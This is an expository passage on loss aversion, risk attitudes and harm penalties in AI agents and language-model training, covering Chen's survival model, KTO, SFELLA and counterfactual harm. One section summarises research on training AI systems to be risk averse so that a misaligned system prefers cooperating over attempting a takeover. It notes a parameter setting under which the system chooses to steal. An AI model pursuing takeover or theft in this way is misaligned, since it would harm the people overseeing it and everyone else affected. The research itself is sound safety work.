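Chen's model keeps track of one number, S, which could stand for an animal's food or a firm's cash. If S falls to 0 or below, the run ends in a catastrophe. At each step the agent chooses between a safe action, which changes S by a fixed amount s, and a risky one, which raises S by w with probability p and otherwise lowers it by ℓ. The reward is the change in S, so losing 30 counts exactly as much as gaining 30. The value V(S) of a position is the best discounted total the agent can expect from there, and it equals the larger of these two amounts:

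safe: s + γV(S + s)

risky: p[w + γV(S + w)] + (1 − p)[−ℓ + γV(S − ℓ)]

Chen then measures how much value a loss would take away compared with what a win would add:

loss sensitivity = [V(S) − V(S − ℓ)] / [V(S + w) − V(S)]

In the baseline case, γ is 0.95 and the safe action adds 1. The risky action adds 24 with probability 65% and subtracts 30 otherwise, an average gain of 5.1. An agent that looked only one step ahead would always take the risky action. The optimal planner plays safe when S is 30 or less, where a single loss would end the run, and takes the risky action above that. Its loss sensitivity peaks near this boundary and settles at about 2.23 as S increases, although the reward function gives no extra weight to losses.

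The figure of 2.23 has a closed form. Far from the edge, V(S) approaches 102, the value of betting forever with no catastrophe to worry about. We can call the remaining gap the shortfall. Chen proves that, at a distance, each win multiplies the shortfall by a constant z below 1, and each loss multiplies it by z^(−r), where r is ℓ/w. The shortfall now must equal the discounted average of the shortfall after a win and after a loss, which gives an equation for z:

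γ[pz + (1 − p)z^(−r)] = 1

A loss adds z^(−r) − 1 times the current shortfall and a win removes 1 − z times it, so

loss sensitivity far from the edge = (z^(−r) − 1) / (1 − z)

With the baseline numbers, z is about 0.60. A win removes 40% of the shortfall and a loss adds 89%, which is 2.23 times as much.

Chen solved the model for 495 combinations of parameters. Chen checked the formula on 343 growth cases, in which the safe action gains and the bet gains more on average, and found a median error of 0.14%. In such cases, the loss sensitivity is always above 1 if the possible loss is at least as large as the possible win. With equal wins and losses and γ = 0.95, it is 1.55 at a win probability of 55%, 2.14 at 65% and 4.34 at 80%. Scaling all the payoffs up or down has no effect. An agent that learned by trial and error, without knowing the probabilities, reached nearly the same values as the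 exact solution.

The match with the human figure of 2.25 is therefore a coincidence of the parameters, and Chen doesn't claim to explain human behaviour. The ratio also doesn't measure caution. Far from the edge, the planner takes the bet at every step even though its loss sensitivity is still 2.23, because the benefit of a win and the harm from a loss are both tiny there.

### Counting the danger twice

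We can infer from Chen's model what happens if a designer adds loss aversion to this planner, though Chen doesn't test it. Suppose the designer multiplies every loss by 2.25 in the baseline case. The bet then scores 0.65 × 24 − 0.35 × 2.25 × 30, or about −8, against +1 for the safe action. The agent now chooses the safe action everywhere, even thousands of units from the edge, and its position is worth 20 instead of nearly 102.

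The loss-averse planner gains no safety in return. The original planner bets only when a loss would still leave it above 0, and its safe action always moves it up, so it never reaches the catastrophe if it starts above 0. Its plan already accounts for the danger, so adding the loss-aversion coefficient counts that danger twice.

This inference depends on the planner having the right value for the catastrophe and looking far enough ahead to foresee it. If the designer left the catastrophe out of the reward function, or the agent plans only a few steps ahead, extra weight on ordinary losses could partly compensate. That correction would be imprecise, because it would apply equally to losses that don't bring the agent near the catastrophe. Chen's model is also very simple, with two actions and one boundary, and few real agents have a perfectly safe action.

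A heavier penalty can also fail to make an agent cautious. In Chen's decline cases, both actions lose on average. In the main example, the safe action subtracts 16 per step, and the risky one adds 30 with probability 40% and subtracts 50 otherwise, an average loss of 18. The catastrophe is worth −100,000. The planner mostly takes the safe action, but it gambles within 16 units of the edge because the safe action would certainly cause the catastrophe at the next step. A win would postpone the catastrophe, and discounting makes a later catastrophe less bad. The planner chose the risky action in the states nearest the edge in all 69 decline cases.

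So raising the penalty wouldn't stop the gambling. If the catastrophe were worth −1,000,000, the benefit of postponing it would also be roughly ten times as large. A larger penalty can make an agent more cautious only if the agent has some option that avoids the penalty or makes it less likely. Copying human loss aversion wouldn't help, because the reflection effect leads people to gamble in the same position. A designer who wants a failing agent to stop quietly has to make stopping score better than a last gamble, for example by giving the agent a way to hand over control that doesn't count as the catastrophe.

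### Whose attitude to risk

People may want an agent that acts for them to follow their own attitude to risk, which is a separate issue from whether loss aversion makes the agent better at its task. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities with funding from OpenAI, examines this issue. In one of its examples, two diners agree that a fashionable restaurant is more than twice as good as a mediocre one, and that they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. One takes the chance and the other books the mediocre place. An assistant that knew only their ratings and the odds couldn't tell which diner it was working for.

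Most people are closer to the cautious diner. In experiments by Holt and Laury that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, 56% to 81% of participants were risk averse, depending on the condition, and 6% to 15% sought risk. Risk aversion is broader than loss aversion, since someone can prefer a certain gain to an uncertain one even when no loss is possible.

The case for following the user's attitude to risk is strongest when the agent acts as their representative, such as an assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in their name. If it takes chances that they never would, it misrepresents them. The case also depends heavily on whether people value caution for its own sake. Suppose a financial adviser secretly puts a cautious client's savings into a very risky investment and makes a profit. The client has lost nothing if their caution was only a means of getting money, but the adviser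 has still wronged them if they also cared about not having their savings put at risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast agents that represent their users with off-the-shelf tools, whose developers set their attitude to risk and whose users choose between them by their track records, much as investors choose between funds.

Copying a user's loss aversion closely can work against the user when an agent makes many decisions. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* describes a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails. Many people would refuse a single toss, and so would an agent with Tversky and Kahneman's value function. But 100 tosses bring in $12,500 on average, with only about a 7% chance of an overall loss. An agent that copied the user's refusal at each toss would turn down all 100, which is probably not what the user wants. The paper also reproduces model portfolios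 from the broker Charles Schwab, in which the cautious investor earned less. From 1970 to 2014, $10,000 would have grown to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio and $892,000 in the aggressive one, though the aggressive portfolio's maximum loss was 44%, against 14% for the conservative one.

Developers often won't know a user's attitude to risk, or will build one agent for many users. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that whoever decides for someone else in this situation should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, the driver of a carpool discovers that the back seatbelts don't work. The driver would need everyone's permission to set off anyway, but could repair the seatbelts and arrive late without permission, even if all the passengers would have preferred to go without them.

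Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that the principle can't serve as a neutral default, because treating a missed gain as no harm already assumes strong risk aversion. An over-cautious financial planner, for example, deprives a client of a chance at higher returns, and future income is the same kind of good as past savings. I think this reply works for money but is weaker for seatbelts, where the possible loss is an injury and the possible gain is a few minutes. Buchak's example is persuasive because the harm is large, which an ordinary penalty proportional to the damage would also capture.

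An agent has much less reason to follow its user's attitude to risk when other people bear the risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* describes a self-driving car that goes 30 miles per hour over the speed limit because its passenger hates being late. The car is following the passenger's aversion to a loss, but it endangers everyone else on the road. The paper accepts that developers should limit which attitudes an agent may adopt in such cases, but it gives no general rule for setting the limit.

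An agent can have a different attitude to risking its own resources than to risking the user's. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill make a case for training AI systems to be cautious about their own money and computing power. They worry that a system with goals its developers didn't intend might attempt a takeover. If each extra dollar is worth less to it than the last, a small but likely payment for cooperating can be worth more than an even chance of controlling everything. Thornley and MacAskill suggest the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw), where w is the system's wealth in dollars. With a = 0.01, a 51% chance of about $394 is enough to outweigh a 50% chance of unlimited wealth. The same system could still take risks with a client's money if its pay rewarded that, just as hedge funds reward cautious traders for taking risks.

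This function has no reference point, so relabelling losses as gains doesn't affect the system's choices. However, its parameter a can be set too high. Offered a 99% chance of stealing $10 or a 51% chance of earning $394 honestly, a system with a = 0.01 chooses to earn the money. Once a exceeds roughly 0.07, it chooses to steal, because almost all amounts above zero then have nearly the same value and only the probability matters.

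Training an agent to a chosen degree of caution is difficult. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four language models towards a = 0.01 by having each imitate a copy of itself that was prompted with a description of this character. The models became much more likely to choose the option that is best at a = 0.01 on test questions that listed options with stated probabilities, although the training material contained no such lists. However, the larger of the two Gemma models was too cautious on every question in a test of gambles close to its intended point of indifference. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards over later ones, although they were not trained to do so.

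## Objectives that copy loss aversion

Some researchers have built loss aversion into the objective itself, so that a formula, rather than a separately chosen penalty, determines how much a loss counts. One attempt used grid-world agents with several goals, and another used language models that learn from replies marked as good or bad.

### Several objectives, one score

So far, the delivery robot has received a single reward that combines parcels delivered and vases broken. A designer can also keep the two separate, so that the robot learns one estimate for deliveries and another for damage. If setting out yields 9 in deliveries and −8 in damage on average, the value of setting out is the pair (9, −8). The robot then needs a rule for ranking such pairs.

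The simplest rule adds the entries, perhaps after weighting them, so the exchange rate between parcels and damage stays fixed however much damage the robot has already done. A maximin rule ranks each action only by its worst entry. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, look for a rule between these two. They point out that with dozens of objectives, almost every action is bad for at least one of them, so a strict maximin agent would do nothing most of the time.

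Their method multiplies the value x of each objective by a scaling factor c, passes the result through a curved function f, and adds everything up:

score = f(c₁x₁) + f(c₂x₂) + …

They want f to be loss averse, so that an objective in a bad state gets priority while the others still count. An objective may represent a moral view or a person's preferences, and they want to avoid outcomes that are terrible under any objective. They also want f(0) to be 0, so that f doesn't turn a gain into a loss when the agent compares an action with doing nothing, which has a value of 0. In a longer 2023 version, they added that the agent must stay sensitive to gains, because an agent that only avoids losses has no practical use.

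### Four functions

They propose four functions, written here with c = 1:

- SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion): ln(x + 1) for a gain and 1 − e^(−x) for a loss
- ELA (exponential loss aversion): 1 − e^(−x) for gains and losses alike
- LELA (linear-exponential loss aversion): 1 + x − e^(−x)
- SEBA (squared error based alignment): x for performance objectives and −x² for alignment objectives, which measure harm and must never rise above 0

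ELA is almost the same as an earlier function called MORE, which is −e^(−x). ELA adds 1 to each term, but this doesn't change which action has the highest score, and agents using the two functions behaved identically in tests.

SFELLA weighs losses more heavily relative to gains as the amounts grow. It turns a gain of 0.1 into 0.095 and a loss of 0.1 into −0.105, so the loss weighs 1.1 times as much as the gain. It turns a gain of 3 into 1.39 and a loss of 3 into −19.1, a ratio of 13.8. The ratio passes 2.25, the usual figure for people, when the amounts are about 0.89. In the human value function, the ratio is 2.25 for amounts of every size.

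The functions differ most in how much good it takes to offset harm. The table shows the gain in one objective that offsets a loss in another.

| Loss | SFELLA | ELA | LELA | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 4.6 | No gain is enough | 1.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 194 million | No gain is enough | 21 | 9 |

Under ELA a gain can never score more than 1, so no single gain can offset a loss above 0.69. SEBA squares harms, so it is loss averse only for harms larger than 1. A harm of 0.1 counts for only a tenth as much as a gain of 0.1.

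For losses, SFELLA also curves the opposite way from the human function, so each additional unit lost lowers the score by more than the last, not less. A certain loss of 1.5 scores −3.5, while an even chance of losing 3 or nothing scores −9.5 on average, so SFELLA favours the certain loss. The human function gives −3.2 and −3.0, so it favours the gamble. SFELLA thus copies the human asymmetry between gains and losses but not the preference for gambling over a certain loss.

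That comparison assumes that the designer applies f to each possible outcome and then averages the results. In their experiments, Smith and colleagues applied f to the agent's estimates, which are already averages. Both options above have an estimate of −1.5, so they get the same score. The order matters a great deal for rare disasters. A 1% chance of losing 10 has an average of −0.1, which SFELLA turns into −0.105, but the same risk scores −220 if the designer applies SFELLA to the outcomes first. An agent like those they tested therefore reacts strongly to a large expected harm but has no special aversion to a small chance of a very large harm.

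### Units and the zero point

Multiplying all rewards by the same number can change the best policy under SFELLA, but not under a plain sum. Suppose again that a delivery is worth 10 pounds and the vase 80, and that the designer can record these amounts in any unit.

| Unit of reward | Delivery | Vase | Penalty ratio after SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of pounds | 0.01 | −0.08 | 8.4 |
| Hundreds of pounds | 0.1 | −0.8 | 12.9 |
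| Tens of pounds | 1 | −8 | About 4,300 |
| Pounds | 10 | −80 | About 2 × 10³⁴ |

A designer who uses the loss-aversion formula still chooses a penalty in effect, because the choice of unit determines how heavily losses count. The researchers accept that scale matters. They designed SFELLA for values mostly between −3 and 3, and suggest scaling each objective so that its typical distance from zero is 1. In the experiments they left c at 1, although the values ranged much more widely.

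The choice of zero point also affects how the objectives are weighed against each other. Under ELA, lowering all the values of one objective by 1 multiplies its weight relative to the others by e, or about 2.7. Under SFELLA, the same change can move an outcome from the logarithmic half of the function to the exponential half.

### Carrying bottles

The first experiment used four small grid worlds that Vamplew and colleagues had designed to test whether agents avoid side effects. In Breakable Bottles, the agent fetches two bottles from one end of a five-square corridor and delivers them to the other. It earns 25 per bottle and loses 1 per step. It can carry both bottles at once, but then on each square between the ends it has a 10% chance of dropping one. A separate alignment reward falls by 1 when a bottle is on the floor. Unbreakable Bottles is the same except that the agent can pick up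 a dropped bottle. In Sokoban, the agent has to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where it stays stuck, or to the side, which takes longer. In Doors, the agent can walk around a wall in 10 steps, go through the doors in 6 and leave them open, or go through in 8 and close them.

The agents were judged by a hidden score that they never received. It equals the task reward minus a penalty for damage left at the end, such as 50 per broken bottle. In Doors, an agent scores about 42 by closing the doors, 40 by taking the long way round, and at most 34 by leaving doors open.

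Rough arithmetic for Breakable Bottles shows how SFELLA changes an agent's choice. Fetching the bottles one by one takes about 14 steps and leaves a task reward of 36. Carrying both takes 6 steps and leaves 44 if nothing falls, but a bottle falls about 27% of the time. An agent that adds the two rewards weighs a gain of up to 8 against an expected loss of 0.27 and carries both. SFELLA shrinks the gain to ln 45 − ln 37, or 0.20, and raises the loss to 0.31, so the agent makes two trips. Multiplying the task rewards by 100 hardly changes the 0.20 gain, because the difference between two logarithms depends on the ratio of the amounts. Two trips are also better on the hidden score, because a 27% chance of losing 50 lowers the expected score more than 8 extra steps do.

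The main competing method was thresholded lexicographic ordering, also from Vamplew and colleagues. It first compares actions by their alignment value, treating all values above a set threshold as equal, and uses the task reward only to break ties. Its designers had tuned the threshold for these four worlds.

Each agent learned for 5,000 episodes and then ran another 100 without learning, and the researchers repeated everything 100 times. They tested nine versions of each world: the original, four with the task reward multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100, and four with the alignment reward multiplied by the same factors.

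SFELLA scored well during learning in more of these versions than any other agent. Its clearest lead over the thresholded agent was in Breakable Bottles. After training, the two performed the same in both bottle worlds and in Doors, so SFELLA's advantage was that it learned faster and made fewer mistakes along the way. In Sokoban, SFELLA did badly even with the original rewards, and the thresholded agent was better overall. The researchers had expected SFELLA to do better than the thresholded agent when the alignment reward changed scale, because it has no threshold to mistune. Of the 16 versions with a rescaled alignment reward, SFELLA was better in 5, worse in 2 and not clearly different in the other 9.

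They focused their report on SFELLA, the best of their new functions, but they picked it using the same worlds in which they compared it with the rival, so its lead may be somewhat smaller in new environments. ELA did well only in Breakable Bottles. SEBA did worse than a plain sum because it requires an alignment reward that is never positive. These worlds base the reward on changes, so undoing damage produces a positive number, and SEBA penalizes the agent for cleaning up because it subtracts the square of that number.

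### Why the thresholded agent stalls

The thresholded agent was slower in Breakable Bottles because it sometimes froze. Early in training, agents try actions at random and sometimes pick up the second bottle. They have no action for putting it down, and any way of finishing the task now risks dropping a bottle, which is enough risk to push the alignment value below the threshold. Waiting carries no such risk, and because alignment comes first, the agent waits regardless of how many steps it loses.

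In some repetitions the task reward stopped improving around episode 2,000 and didn't catch up with SFELLA's until around episode 4,000. By then the agent was exploring less and no longer picked up the second bottle by accident. It hadn't learned what to do when it was holding two bottles.

Under SFELLA, waiting keeps lowering the estimated task reward, and once that estimate falls below zero, the exponential applies to it as well. A task total of −3 scores −19, far worse than the −0.31 for the risk of a dropped bottle, so the agent walks on. The researchers think the thresholded agent's policy of freezing is probably the best one if a minimum level of safety is essential and the task is optional. They also suggest that the agent could ask a human for help when the curved functions rule out an action that a plain sum would choose and no other workable plan remains.

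A second experiment tested whether SFELLA learned faster because it responds to every small change. The researchers rounded the estimates of one objective to multiples of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 before applying the function. Coarser rounding generally made performance worse, most visibly in Breakable Bottles, and at the coarsest levels SFELLA performed worse than the thresholded agent. In Unbreakable Bottles, coarser rounding of the alignment estimates helped slightly. The results support their explanation, but badly placed steps could also hurt performance, and the researchers varied only the size of the steps. For Sokoban, they first searched for the reward scale that suited SFELLA best, although a function without a threshold was meant to avoid this kind of tuning.

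### Food, drink and gold

The third experiment tested sensitivity to gains. It used a world created by Rolf, who had proposed MORE. The world has a food square, a drink square and a gap between them. Each step on the food square adds 0.1 food and removes 0.09 drink. Each step on the drink square adds 0.02 drink and removes 0.018 food. Each step in the gap removes 0.001 of both.

A linear agent, which adds up food and drink, gains 0.01 per step by standing on the food square forever while its drink runs out. An agent can keep both levels positive by spending about five steps at the drink for each step at the food. In 100 runs of 20,000 steps, the linear agent settled on one resource, while the MORE and SFELLA agents moved between the two. Over the last 5,000 steps, MORE and SFELLA hardly differed.

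The researchers then added a gold square, which uses up as much drink and food as the most draining of the other squares but yields gold, a resource that never runs down. With gold at 0.1 per step, SFELLA didn't show the advantage they had predicted. They doubled the yield repeatedly up to 1.6, with 10 runs at each level. At the highest yield, SFELLA spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps on the gold square and MORE spent 40, which comes to about 413 units of gold for SFELLA and 64 for MORE.

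MORE's visits to the gold square peaked at a yield of 0.2 to 0.4 and then declined. Its score for gold has a fixed ceiling, so when each visit brings more gold, fewer visits are enough to get close to it. SFELLA's logarithm has no ceiling, so more gold always raises its score.

SFELLA got more gold but slightly less food and drink, which the researchers count as a success because the gain was large and the loss small. That judgment depends on what the objectives stand for. If "drink" were the safety of bystanders and "gold" were profit, the same result would mean that the agent accepts more danger to bystanders as profits rise. Because SFELLA is sensitive to gains, a large enough gain can outweigh some harm. ELA prevents this for any loss above 0.69, but it does so by making the agent nearly indifferent to further success.

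### Language models that stop balancing

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) studied how language models handle several objectives. They gave simple text tasks to Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. In one task, the model had to keep two quantities near their targets while both drifted at random, much as a body regulates temperature and water. In another, it divided up to ten units per step between two goods, and each extra unit of a good added less reward than the last. After every step the model saw its rewards, which correctly penalised overshooting or imbalance. Each model did every task 10 times, with 100 steps each time.

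Both models could mostly keep a single quantity on target. With two quantities, they often began well and then kept increasing one of them without limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini began raising its consumption of the second quantity by 5 at a time, and by step 99 that quantity was 10,984 above its target. In a run of the other task, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its units fairly evenly for a few steps, then gave all ten to the first good until the end, finishing with 1,076 of one and 154 of the other. A hint that balance was necessary helped considerably, though some runs still failed.

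Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that developers train language models on linear sums of objectives. They note that a 2022 Anthropic paper combined helpfulness and harmlessness by linear weighting. Under a linear sum, ten units per step give the same total however the model divides them among the objectives, so the model has no reason to balance them. With concave functions such as SFELLA, balancing would score best.

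But they didn't train any model, so this remains a hypothesis, and they offer others. The models may have copied their own recent actions, which would also explain why they failed after a good start and rarely recovered. The rewards shown to the models already had the right shape, and the models still failed. Seeing such a reward in a prompt is different from being trained on it, but the result is a reason not to expect the formula alone to produce good behaviour.

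### Training on good and bad replies

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which applies prospect theory to the training of language models. Direct preference optimization (DPO), an established method, learns from pairs of replies where a person prefers one to the other. KTO needs only single replies labeled desirable or undesirable, which are easier to collect.

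Training starts from a reference model. For each labelled reply, KTO computes how much more likely the model has become to give it:

r = ln(probability under the current model / probability under the reference model)

The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the current model's own replies, which Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate roughly from other replies in the same batch. The value of a reply is then

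w_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) if the reply is desirable

w_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and β, often 0.1, sets how quickly it flattens. The paper writes the weights w_D and w_U as λ_D and λ_U, which are different from the penalty ratio λ. Training adjusts the model to raise the average value. A good reply counts as a gain only if its likelihood has risen more than that of the model's replies in general, so the model can't raise the average value by moving away from the reference model indiscriminately.

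KTO uses a logistic function because the power of 0.88 in the human value function made training numerically unstable. Like the human function, the logistic flattens out for both large gains and large losses, so KTO treats large losses in the opposite way to SFELLA. The size of the update from a reply is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which is greatest at the reference point. With β = 0.1, a reply whose r is 50 away from z₀ produces an update about 38 times smaller than one at the reference point. In a reply of 200 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time), 50 means that each token has become about 28% more likely on average.

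Ethayarajh and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a "good" reply that the model is extremely unlikely to produce may just be mislabelled. They also warn that the model may fail to learn from examples that are hard but necessary. The same property means that an undesirable reply, such as a harmful one, gets only a weak correction once the model has become very likely to produce it.

The two weights set a threshold much like the tolerated risk. Suppose several people label the same reply and a share q of them call it undesirable. The upward push is proportional to (1 − q)w_D and the downward push to q·w_U, with all other factors equal. The model becomes more likely to give the reply as long as

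q < w_D / (w_D + w_U)

With equal weights, the majority decides. If undesirable labels weigh 2.25 times as much as desirable ones, about 31% of the labellers are enough to make a reply less likely. If the weights were reversed, a reply would still become more likely even if two thirds of the labellers objected to it. Weighting bad replies more heavily therefore gives a minority something close to a veto, whether or not the minority is right.

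### What varying the weights did

Despite its name, KTO has no loss aversion by default, because it gives desirable and undesirable replies the same weight (w_D = w_U = 1). Ethayarajh and colleagues tried other values of w_D on a version of the Zephyr model, keeping w_U at 1. In the table below, the rows give the weight of an undesirable reply relative to a desirable one, and the columns give scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and reasoning.

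| Relative weight of bad replies | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | BBH (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.4 | 47.0 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
| 1.33 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 30.3 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| 0.75 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 45.4 |
| 0.5 | 58.1 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.3 |

Weighting bad replies twice as heavily as good ones, which is close to the human coefficient, lowered the reasoning score by 22 points, well below the 46.3 the model had scored before this training. Doubling the weight of good replies instead lowered the mathematics score more. Equal weights did best on three of the four tests. The programming scores don't fit the pattern, but HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the differences there amount to a handful of answers.

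They generally advise setting the weights so that the total for desirable replies, which is their weight times their number, is between 1 and 1.5 times the total for undesirable ones. With ten undesirable examples for each desirable one, this means a w_D of 10 to 15. The rule favours gains, and they suggest this is because most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones.

Other changes to the formula show where KTO's advantage comes from. With equal weights, KTO scored 53.5 in mathematics on the Zephyr model, against 40.0 for DPO. Removing the reference point lowered the mathematics score by 4 points and the reasoning score by 3.6. Replacing the curve with a straight line cut the reasoning score to 6.1. Replacing σ with its logarithm, the curve that DPO uses, lowered the mathematics score by 11 points and the reasoning score by 9.4. That curve is loss averse because, measured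 from zero, a loss of 3 weighs about 3.7 times as much as a gain of 3. In these tests, the reference point and the curve's flattening helped, while the version with built-in loss aversion did worse.

KTO matched or exceeded DPO's performance in models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. On Llama-7B, it still outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples and set w_D to 13.33 to compensate. Human judges preferred the KTO model's answers to reference answers 72.9% of the time, against 62.1% for the DPO model. Ethayarajh and colleagues nevertheless think that a value function fitted to gambles with money almost certainly differs from the way people judge text.

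*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) extends the idea to models that generate images, and *MR-Align* (2025) uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual. According to the latter paper, KTO is robust when good examples greatly outnumber bad ones, or the reverse, because it handles the two separately. Used this way, the two weights correct for an uneven dataset, which has little to do with how bad a loss is.

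Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a larger total weight on undesirable replies may work better for tasks where avoiding bad outcomes matters more, such as preventing toxic language. The scores in the table show how much a heavier weight on these replies reduces capability, but not how much harm it prevents.

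## Penalising harm relative to a baseline

A heavier weight on harm affects only the outcomes that count as harm. If a reward function subtracts 240 for a broken vase, a delivery robot loses 240 whether it knocked the vase over or a cat did. Most people care about the difference, and changing the size of the penalty doesn't capture it. To capture it, the designer has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which requires choosing a baseline.

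### Harm compared with a default action

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts with two treatments for a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but doctors favour Treatment 1 because no patient who would have survived untreated dies after receiving it.

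Their definition needs a default action, which here is no treatment. The harm to a patient is the shortfall against what the default action would have brought the same patient in the same circumstances:

harm = max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

The benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the options compare as follows.

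| Option | Survive | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The 0.1 arises because half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have recovered untreated. Benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which is 0.3 for both treatments, so an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer either. Richens and colleagues have the agent maximise this instead:

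expected utility − λ × expected harm

The parameter λ, called the harm aversion, is different from the penalty ratio of the earlier sections. Expected utility already counts each harm once, so setting λ = 1 counts it twice. Treatment 1 still scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers treatment 1 for any positive λ. If only treatment 2 is available, the agent uses it as long as λ is below 3. Above 3, not treating scores higher.

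Harm aversion also differs from risk aversion. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she gets. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, although it can't leave Alice worse off. If the penalty is large enough, the assistant cancels her investment, because the penalty applies to the market's ordinary swings as well as any the assistant adds. A harm-averse assistant whose default is to leave the investment alone makes the trade if λ is high enough, which on these figures means above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss.

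### Why outcomes alone are not enough

A clinical trial of the two treatments would record survival rates of 50% without treatment and 80% with either one. Those rates are consistent with any harm rate from 0 to 20% for either treatment, because a trial never shows how a treated patient would have fared untreated. The 10% figure above depends on the assumption that the patients whom treatment 2 kills are as likely as other patients to recover on their own.

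Richens and colleagues prove that this gap affects every factual objective, meaning one that averages a number based only on the actual circumstances, action and outcome, as an ordinary penalty does. They call an objective strictly harmful if it can lead an agent to choose one action when another has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. For any factual objective, some change in how outcomes depend on actions makes it strictly harmful, even if the agent retrains after the change. The harm-penalised objective is not strictly harmful in any environment, provided λ is positive.

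The two treatments show how this can happen. Suppose a designer subtracts extra reward for deaths under treatment 2, so the agent chooses treatment 1. The disease then changes, and the treatments swap roles. Treatment 1 now cures 80% of patients and kills 20%, while treatment 2 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest. Both survival rates are still 80%, so retraining gives the agent no reason to switch. It keeps choosing treatment 1, which now kills, out of every ten patients, one who would have lived untreated.

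The theorem assumes a single decision and no hidden factor that influences both the action and the outcome. It also assumes that the person's utility depends on outcomes enough that, for the default action and at least two others, the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of any other. A patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated would break this condition, but few real cases do.

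The result has two limitations. It proves that a damaging change exists, but not that such changes are common. The harm-averse agent also avoids the mistake only because the theorem assumes that the agent has the correct causal model of the new environment. An agent that kept using its old model would also continue with treatment 1. The theorem is therefore a good argument that an agent needs causal knowledge to avoid harm reliably, but the agent would still have to acquire that knowledge.

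Richens and colleagues tested how much benefit harm aversion sacrifices when choosing doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. They took a dose of zero as the default and used a published model, fitted to data from randomised trials, to predict how much each dose reduces symptoms. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. One dose slightly below 19.3 mg halved the expected harm and reduced the average effect by 0.2%, while another reduced the harm by 90% and the effect by 2.0%.

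The trade-off is this favourable because the average effect hardly changes near its peak, so lowering the dose slightly reduces it very little. It may be less favourable in a task whose best option isn't at the top of a smooth curve. These results are calculated from a fitted model, and nobody gave patients the lower doses to check them.

### A rival definition

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares the outcome with a default level of wellbeing rather than a default action. By its definition, an action harms someone if they end up below the default level and taking the action instead of an available alternative caused that outcome instead of a better one.

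Beckers and colleagues use a broader notion of cause, in which an action can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway. In one of their cases, a military drone bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have attacked it and killed everyone there. The refugees would have died either way, so a simple comparison with doing nothing shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues' definition can hold some facts fixed while the action changes. The rebels did not in fact attack, and if that stays fixed and the drone doesn't bomb the camp, the refugees live. By this definition, the bombing caused their deaths. A more general version of Richens and colleagues' definition can handle such cases by following particular causal paths, but Beckers and colleagues object that it gives no principled way to choose the paths.

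They also object to the default action itself. For example, a doctor might prescribe the standard medicine to a patient who then has a rare, severe allergic reaction. If prescribing that medicine is the default action, the harm is calculated as zero because the doctor did what the default required.

The definitions give quite different numbers when applied to the two treatments. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) take being cured as the default level, since effective treatments exist. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, so it harms 20%. Treatment 1 also leaves 20% dead, but only four fifths of them would have survived under treatment 2, so it harms 16%. If nobody is treated, half the patients die. At least one of the treatments would have cured 92% of those, so inaction harms 46% of all patients.

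| Option | Harmed, default action of no treatment | Harmed, default level of being cured |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 20% |

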